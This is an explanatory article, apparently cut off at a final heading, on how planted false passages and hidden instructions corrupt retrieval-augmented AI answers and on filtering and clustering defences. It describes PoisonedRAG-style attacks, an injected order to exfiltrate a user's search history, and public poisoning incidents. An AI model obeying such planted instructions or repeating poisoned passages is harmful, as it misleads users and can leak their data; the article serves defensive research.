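# Defending retrieval-augmented generation against misinformation by filtering and isolating retrieved passages

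## How does a false document change an AI system's answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches texts relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from them. Developers use RAG because what a model learns in training stops at a certain date and is incomplete even before then. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, work this way, as do the search engine Perplexity and many company chatbots that answer from internal files. But if the search fetches even one web page with a false statement, the model may repeat it, and the user may then read the falsehood as the system's own answer.

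### One question, step by step

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks, "What is the highest mountain?" Before any question arrives, the system's operator splits its collection of texts into passages, often about a hundred words long. The operator then runs each passage through an encoder, a program that turns text into a list of several hundred numbers called an embedding. The encoder is trained to give similar numbers to texts on the same subject.

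The system embeds the question as well and scores every passage against it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a passage $T_i$ for a question $Q$ as

$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T_i))$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and for passages (sometimes the same program) and Sim is a measure of likeness, usually the dot product of the two lists or the cosine of the angle between them. Take embeddings of just two numbers, invented for illustration. If the question is (0.8, 0.6) and a passage about Everest is (0.7, 0.7), their dot product is 0.98. A bread recipe at (−0.6, 0.5) scores −0.18, and the system ignores it.

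The system keeps the k highest-scoring passages, commonly five or ten, and pastes them into one prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from those passages. Papers call this undefended form of RAG "vanilla RAG". If one passage names Everest and the rest are about mountains in general, the model answers "Mount Everest".

If someone adds a passage that names Mount Fuji as the highest mountain, its embedding will lie close to the question's because both are about the same subject. At (0.8, 0.5), it would score 0.94. The score measures similarity of subject and doesn't account for truth, so the false passage enters the top five and displaces the lowest-scoring accurate one. The prompt now contains two incompatible answers and nothing to indicate which is correct. The model may answer Everest or Fuji, mention both, or decline to answer. It can fall back on its training for the highest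 mountain, since Everest appears there many times, but that training may include nothing about the side effects of a new supplement.

### False statements, hidden instructions and framing

The Fuji passage explicitly gives a wrong answer to a question that has a correct answer. Retrieved text can also mislead a system in other ways, which require different defences.

A passage can contain instructions to the model instead of information for the reader, such as an order to drop its task and send the user's search history to an outside address. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A command looks out of place in an encyclopaedia article, and Zou and colleagues point to earlier studies in which detectors caught most injected instructions with few false alarms. A false statement about a mountain doesn't stand out in this way, because it has the same form as a true one.

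Text can also mislead by framing or omission, even when every sentence in it is true. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from earlier work on search engines. During a Vatican scandal in the summer of 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" led to separate clusters of pages with different ideological slants. Two news researchers made a similar complaint about chatbots in *Politico* in September 2026, writing that voters were getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries" (quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?*, 2026). The defences that follow mostly look for a wrong answer to remove or outvote, so they may miss a slanted selection of true facts, which need not contain one.

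Many papers test false statements and hidden instructions side by side, and Xiang and colleagues call both retrieval corruption. Zou and colleagues compared the two on three sets of questions. Planted false texts produced the attacker's answer 97%, 99% and 91% of the time, while planted instructions did so 62%, 93% and 71% of the time. A defence that stops instructions may do little against false statements, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which the researchers planted.

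### What the attacker can do

Most of the research on defences shares a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do. In Xiang and colleagues' version, the attacker inserts k′ passages, with any wording and in any position, among the k that the model receives, and k′ honest passages drop out. The attacker cannot edit or reorder the honest passages that remain. Xiang and colleagues concentrate on cases where k′ is less than half of k, reasoning that even people cannot answer accurately when at least half the passages are corrupt. If the model receives five passages, at most two can be false.

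The assumption protects the defender less than it seems to, because an honest passage is only one that no attacker wrote or altered, and it may be irrelevant. If only one of four honest passages about mountains names Everest, a single false passage gives the wrong answer as much support as the right one.

Zou and colleagues describe an attacker who plants texts in the collection, hoping the search will return them. This attacker cannot read the collection or query the language model, and may or may not know which retriever (the search component) the system uses. Planting texts is plausible, since Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

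Studies of attacks on the open web make slightly different assumptions about the attacker. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) assumes the attacker cannot control the search engine's ranking or high-authority sites such as government pages and Wikipedia. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) study an attacker who adds a sentence or two to an existing page, such as a busy Reddit thread. This departs from the usual assumption that attackers cannot edit honest passages. The same passage then contains both true and false information, so a filter that removes it removes both.

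A further difference between experiments matters a good deal for reading their results. In some tests the researchers put the false passage straight among the retrieved ones; in others they put it in the collection, where it must first win a place in the top k. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, call these the in-set and in-corpus settings. Zhang and colleagues give the relation between them for their own attack, which aims to get a product or other entity mentioned in a report:

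$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[E]\,\Pr[M \mid E]$$

Here E is the event that the search returns the altered text, and M is the event that the report mentions the attacker's entity. An in-set test includes the altered text among the retrieved passages for every question, so it measures only P(M | E). If the search returns a false passage half the time and the model adopts it 80% of the time when it does, the in-set rate is 80% but the rate for users is 40%. In-set tests are useful for comparing defences, but they overstate how often an attack would work when the search must first retrieve the altered text.

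### How researchers keep score

The attack success rate is the share of questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen wrong answer. Clean accuracy is the share it answers correctly when there is no attack, and robust accuracy is the share it answers correctly under attack. Some defences also have a certified accuracy, which is the share of questions for which their designers can prove that the answer stays correct whatever an attacker writes in k′ passages.

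Attack success and robust accuracy need not add up to 100%. A system that replies "I don't know" to everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Dekel and colleagues, like many others, count an answer as correct if it contains the right string, and count the attack as successful if the answer contains the attacker's string. A reply that Everest is the highest mountain, although one source names Fuji, would count as both a correct answer and a successful attack.

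Four sets of questions recur in this research.

| Question set | What it asks of a system | Texts searched in PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | To find one fact, in reply to questions people typed into Google | 2,681,468, from Wikipedia |
| HotpotQA | To combine facts, often from two Wikipedia articles | 5,233,329, from Wikipedia |
| MS MARCO | To answer questions people put to Bing, from ordinary web pages | 8,841,823, from the web |
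| RealtimeQA | To answer questions about recent news | Not used |

HotpotQA is hard for any method that reads passages one at a time, because the whole answer may not be in any single passage. RealtimeQA is meant to keep the model from answering from memory, but this works only while the news is newer than the model's training data. Two results on the same dataset may also come from quite different searches. For NQ, Zou and colleagues searched about 2.7 million texts, whereas Dekel and colleagues searched a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia split into 21 million passages.

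### The standard attack

PoisonedRAG has become the usual attack for testing defences, and Dekel and colleagues are among those who use it to generate false passages. Zou and colleagues picked 100 questions with short factual answers from each of NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, and had GPT-4 propose a wrong answer to each question. They then planted five texts per question that stated the wrong answer. Their headline figure is a 90% attack success rate against collections of millions of texts. With PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, and an attacker who did not know the retriever, the success rates were 97%, 99% and 91% respectively. Before the attack, the system had answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly. The attack had similar success rates against seven other models in the same setting, between 88% and 98%.

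These results look more alarming than they should because five planted texts are a minute fraction of a collection of 2.7 million. The model receives only the k passages retrieved for each question, and in this experiment k was also five. On NQ, 96% of the retrieved passages were planted, an average of 4.8 out of five. The model had almost no genuine text to compare with the false text, and a careful human reader given the same passages might have done no better. When Zou and colleagues raised k above five, more genuine passages were retrieved and the attack's success rate fell. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) goes further, arguing that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer.

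In one of Zou and colleagues' comparison runs, the search retrieved fewer of the planted texts, and only 48% of the passages retrieved for NQ questions were false. The attack still succeeded on 69% of questions. Even if the false passages had always arrived in complete sets of five, they could have filled the prompt for at most 48% of questions. So on roughly a fifth of questions or more, the system seems to have given the wrong answer even with some genuine text in the prompt. We don't know how much of that text named the right answer, so the result does not refute the objection, but it does suggest that an attacker can succeed without supplying every retrieved passage.

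### Cases in public AI search

The best-known case involved no attacker. In 2024, Google's AI Overviews told a user whose cheese kept sliding off their pizza to add glue. Zhang and colleagues trace the advice to an 11-year-old Reddit joke. The system had retrieved a relevant passage but treated the joke as serious advice.

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tested this by publishing a false article on his personal website. It ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put him first, citing a South Dakota contest he had invented. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. This is his own account, but the host checked part of it during the interview by searching for another of his inventions, traffic police who excel at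 hula-hooping, and Google's AI Overview described the officers he had made up. A Business Insider reporter later tried to take the hot dog title with her own article and failed. Germain guesses that by then other pages had repeated his claim, including his BBC article explaining that it was false.

The cause is less clear in the third case. In June 2026, AI answers on the search engine DuckDuckGo stated that President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes this partly to members of a Reddit group who post falsehoods for AI systems to pick up, and partly to the AI combining sources badly. AdNews (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, also blames organised posting, though the two outlets give the group slightly different names. Dellinger says Vance's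 death from rabies was a running joke in the group, but he does not establish whether someone also planted the claim about Trump or the model added it. His report includes no explanation from the company.

To estimate how often this happens, Guerra and colleagues ran a test on the live web. They chose 56 data voids, which are topics with little reliable material, published one page on each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. Material from the page or a link to it appeared in 31% of the answers, and in 42% when the page was on a site that search engines could find more easily. Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited the content included a warning about it. These percentages are not attack success rates, because an answer can cite a page without presenting its claims as true.

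The company Podqi studied how often chatbots answering shopping questions showed risky sites, such as imitations of real retailers, and how often they recommended them. According to Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it.

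The usual threat model, in which most passages are honest, also fits data voids worst. There may be no honest passages at all about an invented supplement or contest.

### Filtering and isolation

Two broad kinds of defence are meant to keep the Fuji passage from determining the answer. Filtering removes suspect passages before the model writes. A filter might assess each passage separately or look for signs that several have the same author. Isolation keeps all the passages but separates them. In its simplest form, the model answers the question once from each passage, and an aggregation rule combines the answers. If three passages yield "Everest", one yields "Fuji" and one yields nothing, the system answers "Everest". Xiang and colleagues propose a defence of this kind, called RobustRAG. Filtering depends on a detectable difference between false and accurate passages, and its mistakes remove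 useful text. Zhang and colleagues could block their own attack by discarding all user-written pages, but this made the reports worse. Isolation can work without identifying the false passage, provided that enough of the accurate ones contain the answer.

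## Can a false passage be recognised on its own?

The simplest filters score each passage separately and discard those with suspicious scores. One filter relies on the assumption that planted text reads unnaturally, and another on the assumption that it repeats the question too closely.

A filter's false-positive rate is the share of honest passages it discards, and its miss rate is the share of false passages it lets through. A filter can achieve a miss rate of zero by discarding every passage, so neither rate means much without the other, but many papers give only one. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that 12 reported no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence uses.

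### Unnatural wording

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8. If the last token is a surprise, with a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to 11.2. A perplexity filter discards passages above some threshold, on the assumption that planted text is clumsier than honest text.

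Filtering by perplexity works against gibberish. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) studied planted texts meant to stop a system from answering at all. These had an average perplexity of 290.64, against 15.93 for clean passages. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, disputed that the difference is so clear. In their own test, some planted texts had high perplexity, but many fell within the normal range, and the scores of planted and clean texts overlapped heavily. The results probably differ because the two papers tested different kinds of planted text. Zou and colleagues also found that a threshold low enough to catch most of their planted texts flagged a large share of clean ones. They suspect this is because the false statements were well written by GPT-4.

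A single false word also changes a passage's perplexity too little for a filter to detect reliably. Suppose a passage of a hundred tokens calls Fuji the highest mountain, and the model gives "Fuji" a probability of 0.001 where it would have given "Everest" 0.5. The substitution raises the perplexity of the whole passage by only about 6%. Clean passages differ from each other by far more. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), clean passages for NQ had a mean perplexity of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1, while the planted ones clustered around 12.2.

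Researchers often summarise such overlap with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen planted passage looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* reports 0.548 on NQ and 0.760 on HotpotQA, though its planted texts were meant to degrade the answer rather than make it state a chosen falsehood. *ADMIT* (2025), a study of fact-checking systems, reports an AUC of 0.23, so the planted passages usually looked more natural than the honest ones. The filter flagged over 60% of honest passages and missed over 80% of planted ones. Reversing it to discard the most fluent passages would not solve the problem, because it would also remove some of the most reliable honest text.

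It is unclear what the perplexity scores in two of these results measured. *ADMIT* and Zou and colleagues both report computing them with OpenAI's cl100k_base, a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens but doesn't assign them probabilities. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* used Llama 2, a language model, so it is better evidence on this point.

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) refines this approach by splitting each passage into two chunks and comparing their perplexities. The method flags a passage if the difference is outside the range found in a reference set, on the assumption that planted text is uneven. This could catch a fluent paragraph with gibberish attached, but it may miss a passage that one model wrote from beginning to end, since that text need not be uneven.

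### Too many of the question's words

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start from the fact that a planted passage has to match the question and also state an answer, so it tends to be dense with words from both. Their filter, FilterRAG, first has a small language model read the question and one passage and draft an answer. It then computes

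$$\text{Freq-Density} = \frac{\sum_{w \in (q \oplus a) \cap d} \mathrm{Freq}(w, d)}{\mathrm{UniqueWords}(d)}$$

where q is the question, a is the draft answer, ⊕ joins the two, and d is the passage. The top line counts how often words related to the question or the draft answer occur in the passage, and the bottom line counts the different words in it. Words are related if their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.6. FilterRAG discards passages that score 0.2 or more.

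FilterRAG can give a true passage and a false one the same score. For the question "What is the highest mountain?", the very short passage "Mount Everest is the highest mountain in the world" gives the draft answer "Mount Everest". Counting only exact matches, seven of the passage's nine words appear in the question or the draft answer. Dividing seven by the passage's eight different words gives a score of 0.875. If we change Everest to Fuji, the draft answer changes too and the score stays the same, so FilterRAG would discard both passages. It relies on honest passages being longer and less direct than this, as encyclopaedia text usually is.

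In the main test, each question came with two planted and two honest passages, and the filter kept two of the four. With GPT-3.5 writing the answers, the attack success rate was 3% on NQ, 8% on HotpotQA and 9% on MS MARCO. Without the filter it was 88%, 94% and 82%, but in those runs at least 82% of what the model read was planted. With the filter, accuracy on NQ was 75.6%, compared with 83.1% when the collection contained no planted text. Edemacu and colleagues blame the loss on clean passages that the filter discarded, but they don't give a false-positive rate.

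Accuracy also depends on the threshold. On MS MARCO with GPT-4, it was 84% at a threshold of 0.2. It fell to 62% at 0.1, because the filter discarded too much genuine text, and to 76% at 0.3, where attack success more than doubled to 20%. An operator who has never seen the attack would have trouble choosing a threshold. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the single threshold with a classifier trained on several features, including perplexity. It raised accuracy on NQ to 81.1%, but training it requires labelled examples of planted text.

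In an independent test of FilterRAG, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (*InceptionRAG*, 2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer questions using ten passages, two of them from the PoisonedRAG attack. FilterRAG cut attack success from 32% to 3% on NQ and from 76% to 12% on HotpotQA, but only from 51% to 37% on MS MARCO.

Filters of this kind may also be detecting a quirk of their test passages. Kumar and Sahaym took planted passages from an existing attack and deleted only the prefix that they all shared. The search still retrieved 93% of them, but RAGuard, a published filter, now missed 76% of the passages, up from 19%. Its AUC fell less, from 0.953 to 0.758, so its scores still partly distinguished planted passages from others, but its threshold was now in the wrong place. At least eight of the 21 evaluations in their survey used planted texts with this sort of prefix.

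### Hiding parts of a passage

RAGMask, which Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) present in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, tests which words make a passage match the question. It assumes that a manipulated passage would be irrelevant without some small addition. One of their examples is a seller who adds text to a product page so that it turns up in searches for something else.

The search first returns more candidates than the system needs. RAGMask hides a short stretch of a candidate, embeds the rest, and compares the new similarity score with the old one. If the score falls by at least a set amount δ, RAGMask deletes the stretch; otherwise, it restores the text. After testing every stretch, it ranks the candidates again using the remaining text. A product page whose score falls from 0.80 to 0.30 when one phrase is hidden will lose that phrase and drop out of the ranking. An accurate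 passage also loses some of its score when its most relevant sentence is hidden, so a small δ also removes useful text.

Pathmanathan and colleagues measured this on FiQA, a set of finance questions, hiding ten tokens at a time. The figures below cover only retrieval, not how often a model went on to give a wrong answer.

| Setting | Questions for which the search returned a relevant passage | Questions for which it returned a planted passage |
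|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74% | 95% |
| δ = 0.01 | 66% | 7% |
| δ = 0.05 | 73% | 28% |
| δ = 0.1 | 74% | 49% |

How much RAGMask harms retrieval varies a good deal with the retriever. On NQ, when it hid one token at a time, the share of questions with a relevant passage fell from 94% to 80% for one retriever and from 55% to 35% for another.

RAGPart, the companion to RAGMask, cuts each passage into fragments and embeds them separately. It then averages the embeddings in different combinations and keeps the passages that the search returns most often across them, so a phrase in one fragment has less influence. RAGPart needs less computation than RAGMask at query time, but usually loses more relevant passages. With the retriever Contriever on NQ, the share of questions with a relevant passage fell from 78% to 54% under RAGPart and to 69% under RAGMask.

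Neither method is meant to catch a plain false statement. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a passage placing Mount Everest in Spain. The whole passage is about Everest's location, so it contains no foreign phrase to find, and they argue that no defence at the search stage could reject it.

### Asking a model to judge

Another way to filter is to ask a model directly whether a passage is false. *Why So Gullible?* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested two versions of this, under the name Discern and Answer. The first used a small classifier, trained on honest and altered passages, to judge each passage separately. The second prompted GPT-3.5 to find the altered passages, ignore them, and then answer. GPT-3.5 saw all the passages together, so it could compare them as well as judge each on its own.

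Hong and colleagues first made false passages by swapping the correct answer for a name of the same type, such as Kobe Bryant for Michael Jordan. This sometimes left mismatches, such as a founder whose wife has someone else's surname. They then had GPT-4 rewrite passages to support a different answer, which removed such mismatches. On these harder texts, the classifier caught 63% to 69% of the altered passages. They don't report false-positive rates, but their other figures imply that it wrongly flagged under 2% of unaltered passages. The prompted GPT-3.5 caught about half of the altered passages and flagged roughly 41% to 46% of the unaltered ones, which is little better than chance.

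The classifier looks much better, and it didn't measurably reduce accuracy when no passage was altered. But it may have learned to recognise style rather than falsehood, because the unaltered passages came from Wikipedia and the altered ones from a language model that Hong and colleagues had told to write in a completely different style. It also missed about a third of the false passages, and these greatly reduced accuracy. When 35% of the passages for NQ questions were altered, GPT-3.5 answered 16.0% of the questions correctly without the classifier's verdicts in its prompt and 21.5% with them. It answered 32.0% correctly with no passages at all.

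Dekel and colleagues tested the prompted version again in 2026, with Llama 8B writing the answers and one false passage among five. On NQ, the attack still succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 41% with no defence. The rates were 40% with the defence and 47% without it on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and 64% and 68% on HotpotQA. They did not test the trained classifier, so this result is evidence only against prompting.

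RAGForensics, another model-based judge, did better. It was introduced in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) and uses a language model to identify planted passages. In the test with two planted passages among ten, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that it cut attack success from 32% to 9% on NQ, from 76% to 13% on HotpotQA and from 51% to 8% on MS MARCO. However, they don't report its false-positive rate, and a judge that also discarded most of the honest passages could produce the same numbers.

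### What the wording can't show

Tests based on perplexity, word overlap and masking score a passage using only its text and, in some cases, the question. A passage can therefore become false while its score stays the same, as when a page names the holder of an office and a successor later takes over. These tests can detect signs that a passage was manufactured, which is useful when an attacker has been careless or has had to distort the text to get it retrieved. Honest mistakes don't show these signs, and fluently written lies may not either.

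A judge with relevant knowledge can do better because it can compare the passage with that knowledge. In an example from Edemacu and colleagues, the attacker wants the system to answer that HIV normally causes syphilis. A model that has learned that HIV causes AIDS can reject this claim however well the passage is written. It may not even need that fact if it has learned enough about syphilis to rule out the attacker's answer.

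How well a model answers without any passages roughly indicates how often it has such knowledge. When Zhou and colleagues tested this, Llama 3.1 8B answered 70% of their NQ questions correctly but only 38% of their HotpotQA questions, while GPT-4o answered 76% and 64%. Larger and newer models have more of this knowledge, and the judges in these studies were mostly weak by the standards of late 2026, so a current model would probably catch more false passages than GPT-3.5 did.

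A model's knowledge is most reliable for old, often-repeated facts that haven't changed, and least reliable for recent or private matters, where people most need retrieval. A model that judges passages confidently from outdated knowledge can reject a correct one, such as a passage naming a new office-holder. If it looks the claim up instead, its judgment depends on other retrieved passages, which may also be false.

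## Can planted passages be recognised by their likeness to one another?

A filter that checks passages one at a time ignores how they relate to each other, which matters when an attacker has planted several that support the same wrong answer. These passages must all match the same question and make the same claim. In the PoisonedRAG attack, one language model also writes them all from the same request. Their embeddings therefore lie close together. Honest passages mostly come from different articles and say different things, so their embeddings are usually further apart.

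*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) reports an average cosine similarity on MS MARCO of 0.976 between planted passages and 0.309 between honest ones. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller difference on the same dataset with another encoder. Its distances correspond to cosines of roughly 0.93 for planted passages and 0.77 for honest ones. It also reports that planted passages were closer to one another, on average, than to honest ones in 896 of 900 cases across three attacks and three datasets. Planted passages are therefore consistently similar to one another, but with some encoders honest passages are also fairly similar, which leaves a filter less room for error.

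### Sorting passages into two groups

K-means is a simple algorithm for sorting points into a chosen number of groups. For two groups, it picks two starting centres and assigns each passage to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its passages and repeats until no passage changes group. Take five passages with invented embeddings:

| Passage | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Fuji is the highest mountain (planted) | (0.80, 0.50) |
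| The same claim, reworded (planted) | (0.82, 0.48) |
| Everest is the highest mountain | (0.70, 0.70) |
| How mountains form | (0.60, 0.80) |
| A history of climbing | (0.50, 0.70) |

Suppose the centres start at the first and last passages. The Everest passage is 0.22 from the first and 0.20 from the last, so it joins the last passage's group. The centres then move to (0.81, 0.49) and (0.60, 0.73), and no passage changes group. The two Fuji passages are each about 0.01 from their centre, while the honest passages average 0.09 from theirs. A filter that deletes the tighter group therefore removes only the two false passages.

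If an honest passage about tents, at (0.30, 0.90), replaces the second Fuji passage, K-means still has to make two groups. If the centres start at the Fuji and tent passages, the Everest passage joins the Fuji one. This pair is now the tighter group, so the filter would delete the only correct passage along with the false one.

TrustRAG, the defence by Zhou and colleagues, includes a check against this mistake. Its first stage uses K-means to sort the passages into two groups and looks for a suspiciously dense one. It then measures the shared wording within that group using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. For example, "Mount Fuji is the world's highest mountain" and "Mount Fuji is the highest peak" share five words in order. Doubling that and dividing by the 13 words in the two sentences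 gives 0.77. The first sentence shares only "Mount" and "the" with "Mount Everest lies on the border of Nepal and China", which gives 0.24. TrustRAG removes the group if the overlap is above a threshold of 0.25. Otherwise it keeps the group, on the assumption that it contains genuine passages. In a second stage, the model checks the remaining passages against its own knowledge, which is meant to catch any false ones that the first stage missed.

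Zhou and colleagues tested the first stage alone with Llama 3.1 8B on NQ, retrieving five passages per question.

| Passages planted per question | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, first stage only | Accuracy, first stage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (20%) | 73% | 50% | 43% |
| 2 (40%) | 93% | 2% | 62% |
| 3 (60%) | 97% | 3% | 56% |
| 4 (80%) | 98% | 19% | 51% |
| 5 (100%) | 98% | 6% | 67% |

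The first stage works well against two or more planted passages but stops few attacks that use only one. Zhou and colleagues accept this weakness to keep more honest text. On NQ with no attack, the filter kept 85% of the honest passages with the word-overlap check and only 53% without it. With the check, however, it detected almost no lone planted passages.

Accuracy under attack was highest when the attacker planted five passages. The filter had probably deleted almost every passage, leaving the model to answer from memory. The same model answers 70% of these questions correctly with no passages, so a low attack success rate here doesn't mean the filter kept the genuine passages.

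The rise to 19% at four planted passages is harder to explain. A similar rise, to between 11% and 19%, occurs on all three datasets and with all three models tested, so it is probably not chance. Zhou and colleagues don't discuss it. One possibility is that K-means, which has to divide four similar passages and one different one into two groups, sometimes splits the planted passages and puts some of them with the one that wasn't planted.

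### Estimating how many are planted

Kim and colleagues' filter, RAGDefender, first estimates how many passages are planted, then identifies them. For questions that a single passage can answer, it uses agglomerative clustering, starting with each passage in its own group and merging the two closest groups until only two remain. To decide which group is suspect, it finds the five most prominent words across the passages. If more than half of the passages contain most of these words, it uses the size of the larger group as its estimate of the number of planted passages. Otherwise, it uses the size of the smaller group.

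For questions that need several passages, such as those in HotpotQA, the method computes each passage's mean and median similarity to the others, then counts the passages for which both exceed the typical value for the set.

If RAGDefender estimates that three passages are planted, it next takes the three most similar pairs of passages, because three passages form three pairs. It scores each passage by summing its squared similarities in those pairs, then deletes the three with the highest scores. Both steps are necessary. On NQ, with six planted passages for every honest one, the average attack success rate was 34% with the first step alone, 52% with the second alone and 5% with both. The clustering method also matters. With four planted passages for every honest one, the attack success rate was 16% with K-means and 6% with agglomerative clustering.

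Because agglomerative clustering always leaves two groups, RAGDefender always estimates that at least one passage is planted, and so always deletes something. If the estimate is one, it deletes one member of the most similar pair. A lone false passage has no planted partner, so that pair may well be two genuine passages, in which case RAGDefender deletes one of them and keeps the false passage.

Dekel and colleagues tested RAGDefender again in 2026, with Llama 8B writing the answers. These are their results on HotpotQA:

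| False passages among those retrieved | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, RAGDefender | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 68% | 70% | 15% | 10% |
| 1 of 10 | 66% | 25% | 18% | 19% |
| 2 of 5 | 77% | 32% | 11% | 21% |
| 3 of 10 | 82% | 38% | 7% | 21% |

With one false passage in five, the filter made results slightly worse, apparently because it deleted genuine passages and kept the false one. It did reduce attack success from 41% to 33% on NQ and from 47% to 43% on TriviaQA, but accuracy also fell by five points on each. The filter works much better with two false passages, because it can detect their likeness to each other.

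The result for one in ten shows that the filter can still catch a lone planted passage. Nearly all of the improvement came from the filter, since retrieving more passages without it reduced attack success only from 68% to 66%. Dekel and colleagues don't explain why the filter worked better with ten passages. The reason may be that the formula for HotpotQA counts only passages above the median, so it can delete at most two of five passages but as many as five of ten. A false passage that closely matches the question will resemble several honest ones, and a filter that deletes more passages is more likely to delete it. It would also delete honest passages, which would explain why accuracy rose by only one point.

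Kim and colleagues reported a much better result for a single planted passage, with a 20% attack success rate on HotpotQA. They used a different model, Vicuna 7B, and made sure that the retrieved passages included both of those needed for the answer. Dekel and colleagues used whatever the search returned, which is closer to what an operator would face. Without a defence, the model in their test answered few of the questions correctly.

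### Removing fewer honest passages

GuardRAG doubles the number of passages retrieved, from five to ten in the main tests, and removes near-duplicates. For each question, it then measures the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour, finds the largest gap between these distances, and sets the clustering threshold in the middle of that gap. In one of Jiao and colleagues' examples, the distances were between 0.32 and 0.36 for the five planted passages and 0.61 or more for the other five, so the threshold was 0.49. The planted passages formed one cluster, and each of the others stayed by itself. GuardRAG deletes at most one cluster, which must have at least three passages, choosing the one that best combines relevance to the question, size and tightness.

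On HotpotQA, with three planted passages and Llama 2 13B, attack success fell from 74% to 3% and accuracy rose from 26% to 86%. Retrieving more passages without filtering had almost no effect on attack success. With the filter but only five passages, attack success was 8% and accuracy 60%, so the extra passages mainly helped by supplying honest evidence to replace what the filter removed. The minimum cluster size protects honest passages, but it also lets one or two planted passages escape removal unless they are grouped with honest ones. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is weak when few planted passages are retrieved.

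*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) deletes a passage only if two filters both flag it, a rule meant to protect genuine passages. The first filter flags passages that lie very close to the centre of a K-means cluster. The second uses a language model to list the people, things and relations in each passage and compare them with ten documents that a person has verified. After filtering, the model checks for conflicts among the remaining passages, the question and its own knowledge.

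With Llama 3.1 8B on NQ and one planted passage in five, SeCon-RAG had 87% accuracy and 4% attack success, compared with 79% and 11% for TrustRAG with both of its stages. On HotpotQA with all five passages planted, SeCon-RAG was still more accurate (72% against 67%), but attacks on it succeeded more often (11% against 3%).

It isn't clear how much of the protection comes from clustering. In tests with Mistral 12B on HotpotQA, removing both filters raised attack success from 8% to 25%, while removing the final conflict check raised it to 56%. The verified documents may not contribute much either. In one of Si and colleagues' examples, the reference text is about a French aircraft and the passages are about who recorded a love song. The model's output stated that neither passage had anything in common with the reference, yet it scored the accurate passage low for misleading content and the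 false one high. The scores must therefore have come from the model's own knowledge.

### When honest passages are alike

Clustering can show that passages agree, but not whether they are right. Dozens of newspapers may print the same agency report, and many websites copy Wikipedia. Independent writers also use similar words for simple facts. A filter that treats close agreement as suspicious may therefore remove passages because the answer they give is well supported.

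Jiao and colleagues tested this by adding copies and paraphrases of correct passages, with no attack. Accuracy stayed at 90% with near-identical copies, because GuardRAG removes duplicates before it looks for clusters. Paraphrases were different enough that they were not removed as duplicates, but similar enough to form a cluster. GuardRAG then deleted 36% of the legitimate passages, and accuracy fell to 72%.

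The same thing can happen during an attack. For a question about which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania, the search returned five planted passages naming Montgomery County, four honest passages with the correct answer, Lehigh County, and a page of apartment listings. The planted and honest passages were so similar that GuardRAG put all nine in one cluster and deleted them, leaving the model only the apartment listings to read. The model still gave the right answer, presumably from memory, but it might have had no answer for a less familiar place.

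### When planted passages differ

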